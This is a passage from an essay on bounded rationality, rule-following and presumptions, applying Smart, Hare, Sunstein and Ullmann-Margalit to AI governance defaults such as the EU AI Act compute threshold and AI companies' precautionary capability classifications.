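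The government also has to decide how often to reopen the question. Icard discusses work by Bratman and others, who point out that a person who asks at every step whether her plan is still the best one loses the benefit of having a plan. Never asking is no better, but in simple simulated environments, even very basic rules for when to reconsider can do as well as any other rule. That result is encouraging for anyone who relies on a short list of defeaters, although a government faces more surprises than these simulations contain.

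### Serving expected utility or replacing it

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the success of simple rules implies for expected utility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that nobody doubts the limits of people's memory and processing power, but that how far they should shape theories of rationality is controversial.

On one view, expected utility remains the standard, and rules of thumb help people meet it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers the objection that someone out for a walk would have to evaluate millions of possible actions at every step. It replies that the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which acts people choose and doesn't require them to calculate. Icard takes a similar view. He judges a way of thinking from the outside, by how well it serves the person minus the effort it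 takes, and by this standard the best advice is sometimes not to think at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Herbert Simon's aim to "replace the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real creatures are capable of. Simon suggested that people "satisfice", which means they decide what counts as good enough and accept an option that meets that standard. He later argued that the mind's solutions to hard problems are somewhat arbitrary and probably aren't the best possible under any interesting set of limits. Other researchers add that finding the best strategy for a limited mind is often as hard as the original task, and that evolution couldn't be expected to find it either.

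Icard replies that the best strategy can be a useful standard even if people don't find it or aim at it. He can also fit satisficing into his framework by counting all strategies that reach the chosen level as equally good. This seems right, but it means the framework rules out very little until someone specifies the costs and benefits.

Weatherson's position is between these two. He says David shouldn't maximise expected utility, because that would require him to find the one can on the shelf that is bound to be very slightly better than the others. Most people think David may take any undamaged can. Yet Weatherson's own standard is the best outcome David can get given his limits, including the effort that thinking takes. His disagreement with Icard therefore seems to be mostly about what to call the result.

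He does show that a good choice for a limited person needn't resemble the one a perfect reasoner would make. Suppose someone can win a prize by correctly announcing whether a complicated sentence of logic is true in every possible case, and she can pay a small fee for a computer that will tell her. A perfect reasoner would announce the answer and keep the fee, but a person who can't work it out should pay. Similarly, a government shouldn't reject a long pause just because a government that fully understood superintelligence wouldn't need one.

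Simple rules often work well, and people who want to maximise expected utility can use them without giving up that aim. The harder cases are those where nobody can estimate the expected utility of following a rule. The AI company could test its delay policy by counting dangerous models and adding up the cost of delays. Nobody can run a test like that on superintelligence, so someone who says that "plan on catastrophe" has the highest expected utility is relying on the same guesses about probabilities and values that she hoped to avoid by using the default. She may still be right to use it, but she should check whether other reasonable guesses would also support it. With the values from the opening example, not building superintelligence is the better choice at any probability of catastrophe above 0.4, so a government could follow the default without settling whether the figure is 0.5 or 0.9.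 If reasonable guesses range from 0.1 to 0.9, the government can't rely on the default to decide whether to build.

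## Rules, presumptions and cases that look like exceptions

Suppose the AI company delays every new model by default, but it has paid for an assessment of one model and calculated that releasing that model at once would be better. If the company wants the best results, it seems to have no reason left to delay.

### The charge of rule worship

The best-known version of this argument is in Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). Utilitarians judge right and wrong by consequences. Extreme utilitarians, now usually called act utilitarians, judge each action by its own consequences and use rules such as "keep promises" mainly to save time. Restricted utilitarians, or rule utilitarians, judge an action by whether it follows a rule, and choose the rules by their consequences.

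Smart imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. Someone who is in a hurry should follow it. But suppose she has worked out the consequences, has complete faith in her working, and knows that this case belongs to the other 1%. Smart thinks that following the rule anyway would be "superstitious rule-worship". His argument comes to this:

- A maximiser takes the act with the best consequences.
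- In this case, the act with the best consequences breaks the rule.
- Therefore, a maximiser who keeps the rule is being irrational.

John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, the book of tables that saves sailors from doing astronomy at sea. Smart replies that the real almanac always agrees with the full calculation, while moral rules have exceptions. He asks us to imagine an almanac that is right only 99% of the time, and argues that a navigator who did the long calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to steer by the almanac when the two disagreed.

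He also asks why it should matter that an act belongs to a class of acts that usually turn out well. He compares treating this as a reason for the act to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers have.

### How often the calculation is right

The argument's second premise depends on the calculation being correct. Smart concedes that a navigator who is likely enough to make mistakes might do better to stick to the almanac.

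Suppose the almanac is wrong 1% of the time and the navigator 2% of the time, independently. When exactly one of them is right, it is the almanac about two times in three, so she should follow the almanac even though her own calculations are 98% accurate. If she repeated the calculation and got the same position, she should probably trust it over the almanac, since two separate slips would rarely produce the same wrong answer.

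Repeating the reasoning helps much less against bias. Smart's example is an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, and would probably do so again if he reconsidered the decision. Smart thinks this man is more likely to reach the right utilitarian answer by trusting ordinary morality.

Mistakes in one direction can also cost more than mistakes in the other. Suppose a correct exception to a rule gains 1 and a wrong one loses 10. If p is the probability that an exception is correct, breaking the rule is better on average only if:

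p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10

This requires p to be above 10/11, or about 91%. The AI company should delay any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous, so it has to be more than 98% sure before it makes an exception.

The 91% applies to the cases where the calculation recommends an exception, and a calculation that is right in 95% of all cases can be right in far fewer than 91% of those. The table covers 10,000 cases under Smart's rule, which is best in 99% of them, and assumes the calculation is right 95% of the time both when the rule is best and when an exception is.

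| | Cases | Calculation favours keeping the rule | Calculation favours breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the rule is best | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |
| Breaking the rule is best | 100 | 5 | 95 |

Someone who followed the calculation would make 590 exceptions, and only 95 of them, or 16%, would be correct. She would gain 95 and lose 4,950. For 91% of her exceptions to be correct, she would need a method that was right about 99.9% of the time.

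This protects good rules much better than bad ones. If the rule were best in only 60% of cases, the same method would recommend 4,100 exceptions, and 3,800 of them (about 93%) would be correct, so she should act on the calculation. Anyone who defends a default by pointing to human error therefore also needs some evidence that the default is usually right.

Smart could accept all of this. He says that people who count all the less obvious effects will rarely conclude that they should break a moral rule. A person who keeps a rule because her calculation is probably wrong is still choosing the act with the highest expected utility, so the charge of rule worship doesn't apply to her.

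### Two levels of thinking

The first premise, that a maximiser takes the best act, is harder to challenge. One challenge comes from *Moral Conflicts* (1978), a lecture by the philosopher Hare on apparent clashes of duty. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they mostly learned as children. At the critical level, they reason about consequences to settle conflicts between principles and to decide which principles to have.

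Hare imagined an archangel who knows everything and has no bias. The archangel could think critically all the time and would need no principles. At the other extreme is what he called a prole, who can't think critically at all and has to rely on principles that someone else has chosen. Real people are somewhere in between. For them, the best principles are the ones that lead to the best results when people with ordinary weaknesses follow them, even though following them will sometimes lead people to do the wrong thing.

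Smart's own examples fit this account. In one, a man sees somebody drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, dives in without thinking, and saves Adolf Hitler. Smart says that saving Hitler was wrong but that a utilitarian should praise the rescuer, because a readiness to save drowning people is worth encouraging and the next person saved might be Churchill.

In another example, Smart promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital would do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. He thinks the rational act is to give the money to the hospital, but admits he would probably keep the promise out of habit.

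Smart and Hare can agree that the best habits sometimes lead to an act that isn't the best one available. They differ over how much this matters. Smart asks which act is most rational. Someone choosing what sort of person to be, or how to set up a company, also has to ask whether she could have the good habit and still make every justified exception. An archangel could, but a human habit strong enough to work in an emergency will probably also operate on some occasions when it shouldn't.

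Hare's account is less helpful about when to switch from intuitive to critical thinking. He recommends the switch, among other occasions, when a case is so unusual that the ordinary principles may not fit it. But a person who wants to break a rule can nearly always find something unusual about her case, and any case involving superintelligence will be unusual. A government that worked out its answer afresh whenever a case seemed special would no longer have a default. It would do better to list the conditions that would override the default before it has a particular exception in mind.

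### The value of being predictable

Rules can be worth keeping even when nobody makes mistakes. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, study how people and institutions avoid deciding each case from scratch. They point out that other people's need to plan can be a strong reason to settle matters in advance, even if deciding on the spot took no effort and always gave the right answer. For example, people couldn't do much business if courts decided who owned what only after a dispute.

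Smart accounts for this by treating a rule as evidence of what other people will do. In a country where everyone did the opposite of what they were told, a visitor who learned that the rule was to drive on the left should drive on the right.

Smart also imagines four utilitarian drivers approaching a crossroads where there are no traffic rules. If one goes on and the others stop, humanity gains m points. If two or more go on, they crash, and each of them loses n. Suppose each driver has a habit of stopping and keeps to it with probability p. Smart says that a driver should go on only if m > 3n(1 − p), and that since a crash is much worse than missing a train, they will all probably stop.

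Smart's formula seems to be wrong by a factor of two. In the most likely crash, both the driver who goes on and the one who fails to stop are hurt, so the right-hand side should be about 6n(1 − p). If p is 0.99 and m is 0.04n, the driver should go according to Smart's version but stop according to the corrected one. The mistake doesn't affect Smart's conclusion, but he made it when he was under no time pressure.

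A company can gain more from being predictable than from making an exception. Suppose a government agrees not to station inspectors at an AI company as long as the company delays the release of every model, and the agreement is worth 30 units to the company. Secretly releasing one model early would gain it 1 unit. If the government has a 10% chance of finding out and cancelling the agreement, the expected loss is 3 units, so the company should keep its word.

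If there were no chance of discovery, the early release would be the best act by Smart's standard. But the government has to decide beforehand whether to trust the company. If it can tell that the company would cheat whenever cheating was safe, it won't offer the agreement, and the company will lose 30 for the freedom to gain 1 now and then. It would have done better to be the kind of company that doesn't calculate about this promise. Smart could reply that this only shows that it is worth becoming reliable, and that each later act of keeping the promise may still be second best. He would be right about the later act, but a company whose intentions regulators can detect can't become reliable without also accepting those second-best acts.

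### Yudkowsky's advice on who should calculate

In the fourth question of Yudkowsky's 2022 "death with dignity" post, an imagined questioner asks whether, on a cold calculation, it would be better to lie and tell everyone that things are fine. The questioner argues that people would stay calm, and that the liar's faction would have more resources if an unexpected chance of survival came along. Yudkowsky tells him never to reason with expected utilities again, because "it is an art not meant for you".

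Yudkowsky thinks people differ in what they notice when asked about consequences. When asked why they shouldn't rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some mention the chance of getting caught, the costs to other customers and what happens to a society where nobody can trust anyone. They count all of these as consequences without being prompted, and he thinks such people are well suited to reasoning by expected utility.

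Others count only the direct and obvious result, which is that poor people get money. They may know about the harm that bank robbers do, but they see it as an objection to consequentialism instead of as a consequence. Yudkowsky advises these people to stop calculating and ask informally whether an action is good or bad. Otherwise, he says, they will end up like film villains, with a grand plan that the audience can see will fail.

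His advice is consistent with expected utility, since he thinks a full calculation would also come out against robbing banks and lying. If good people lied, nobody could rely on what they said, and they couldn't coordinate even with one another. His advice is about error rates. A person who leaves out most of the indirect harms will recommend many wrong exceptions to ordinary morality, and she is unlikely to be right about 91% of them.

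Someone who overlooks indirect consequences will probably also fail to notice that she does. Yudkowsky suggests that the people he trusts would still find the reasons against robbing a bank if someone disguised the problem by changing the details. She could test herself on a disguised problem in the same way, or show her calculation to a colleague who dislikes the plan. If the consequences the colleague adds reverse the answer, she should be slow to act on her next calculation.

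Smart reports an older form of the same worry. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it quite probable that utilitarians shouldn't spread their doctrine too widely, because most people would apply it badly. Smart disagreed, because he thought the great dangers of his time came from public decisions, such as those about the hydrogen bomb, and that governments needed to think more about consequences and less about their supposed rights.

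People have long experience of theft and lying, so a strong feeling that they are wrong is good evidence against a clever argument for them. But nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, and intuition is a poor guide to whether a safety test is accurate enough. Yudkowsky's advice therefore works best when a calculation supports doing something that ordinary morality forbids, and it doesn't help a government decide whether to fund alignment research.

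### Presumptions

A company can treat its default as a presumption, which it follows until contrary evidence meets a set standard. This lets it make exceptions without reconsidering the default every time. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe a fixed rule as a presumption that nobody can rebut. A restaurant with a flat ban on dogs has to turn away a police officer whose dog is looking for a bomb, while one with a presumption against dogs can let them in.

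In *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*, Engel (2021) sets out the form Ullmann-Margalit gave to presumptions in 1983. Given a fact P, people are to proceed as if Q were true unless they have sufficient reason to believe it isn't. For example, if nobody has heard from a man for seven years (P), a court may proceed as if he were dead (Q). His family can then deal with his property, even though the court hasn't found out what happened to him.

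A presumption differs from a rule with exceptions. Under the rule "keep to the speed limit unless this is an emergency", a driver who doesn't know whether it is an emergency doesn't know what to do. Under a presumption in favour of the limit, she keeps to it until she learns that there is an emergency. Presumptions are therefore most useful to people who have to act before they know whether an exception applies.

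Presumptions also determine who has to produce the evidence. Suppose that, after every available test, a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If critics have to show that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, the company can release it. If the company has to show that the chance is below 5%, it can't. The evidence is the same in both cases, so when the tests are inconclusive, the choice of presumption determines whether the company can release the model.

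Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest choosing between these methods by adding the burden of making decisions to the harm from mistakes. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 cases a year, and its usual rule gives the wrong result in 50 of them. On a common scale, each wrong result counts as 10 and each full examination as 1. Full examinations give the wrong result 2% of the time. Under a presumption, 80 people ask for an exception, including 40 of the 50 who should get one.

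| Method | Cost of examinations | Average number of mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Presumption | 80 | 11.6 | 116 | 196 |
| Case by case | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 1,200 |

The presumption does best here because people who ask for exceptions are much more likely than average to deserve them. It also produces fewer mistakes than examining everyone, since any examination can go wrong. But if an examination cost more than 4.8, the fixed rule would be cheaper.

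A presumption also avoids an objection that Smart raises against rule utilitarians. If they add "do whatever has the best consequences" to their rules, it will conflict with another rule whenever breaking that rule would be best. If they then settle each conflict on its merits, they are back to judging every act separately. A presumption holds until the evidence for an exception meets a higher standard, such as the 91% in the earlier example. Someone who uses that threshold will keep the rule when she is 80% sure that she has found an exception and break it when she is 95% sure, and both choices maximise expected utility.

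Philosophers disagree about whether a presumption has to be likely to be true. Ullmann-Margalit held that being likely is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a presumption. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent whatever proportion of defendants are guilty, partly because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Engel thinks she goes too far if she means that evidence plays no part, because rebutting a presumption takes evidence. He regards presuming as a way of inquiring. When the journalist Henry Stanley found an elderly white man by Lake Tanganyika and said "Dr Livingstone, I presume?", he was asking a question and was ready to hear "no".

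Ullmann-Margalit seems right about how to choose a presumption when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Engel's view is a useful warning that a presumption, once chosen, becomes a fixed rule in practice if nobody ever looks for evidence against it.

### Presumptions about AI models

The European Union's AI Act contains a presumption in almost exactly Ullmann-Margalit's form. Under Article 51, if training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must test it for dangers, reduce them, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

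AI companies have also adopted presumptions. In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it would release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards against theft and against misuse for weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including "High" and the more severe "Critical". OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Both system cards describe the classification as precautionary.

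| Case | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who has to meet it | What would lift the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | The provider | The European Commission accepts the arguments |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Clearly ruling this out | Anthropic | Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold |
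| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Signs of strong biological ability, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm | Enough evidence to satisfy OpenAI that it is below High | OpenAI | OpenAI reclassifies the model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached High in cybersecurity | Ruling it out | OpenAI | OpenAI reclassifies the model |
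| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity | Ruling it out | OpenAI | Evidence that it was below Critical; OpenAI instead found in September that it had reached it |

The European presumption is easy to apply because a company can count its computing before anyone knows what the model can do. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. One company could use 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model, and another could train a dangerous one with fewer. The Act lets the first company try to rebut the presumption, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds and change the threshold as technology improves.

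If people took "cannot rule out" literally, no model could pass, because anyone who follows Cromwell's rule gives some probability to every model being dangerous. The companies must mean something weaker, and in practice they do rule things out. When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it also concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, didn't need those safeguards.

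A numerical standard would help, but there are reasons not to set one. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit discuss why judges refuse to say that "beyond a reasonable doubt" means, say, 97%. The phrase has to cover many different crimes and kinds of evidence, and a single figure might not suit them all. Without a figure, though, the people who apply the standard have to work out more for themselves. An AI company has an extra reason to give at least a range, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it has quietly lowered the standard for a model it badly wants to sell.

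If a company's precautions always turn out to be justified, outsiders can infer that it is probably waiting too long to take them. On the figures used earlier, a company should apply safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. If the models it flags have, on average, a 20% chance of being dangerous, four in five of its precautionary classifications will prove unnecessary.

In the case of GPT-6 Astra, a finding replaced a presumption. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for the finding before tightening its controls, it would have handled a Critical model as a less dangerous one for 25 days. The precautionary approach succeeded in this case,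 but one case can't show how often such precautions are needed.

The finding also changed what someone would have to prove to get the restrictions relaxed. In August, when the evidence was incomplete, it would have been enough to show that Astra fell short of the threshold. From September, they would have had to show either that OpenAI's finding was mistaken or that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI took the second course and began a limited release two days after the announcement, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

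Under the companies' own presumptions, the company that has to produce the evidence also decides whether it is good enough. It is in the same position as Smart's unhappy husband, whose interests distort his judgement. Applying safeguards takes a company time and money, so it will usually be biased towards finding that a model is safe. The bias may sometimes run the other way, since calling a model dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Under the European law, the provider makes the case and the Commission judges it. The Commission doesn't lose sales by rejecting the case, though it can also make mistakes and usually knows less about the model than the company that built it.
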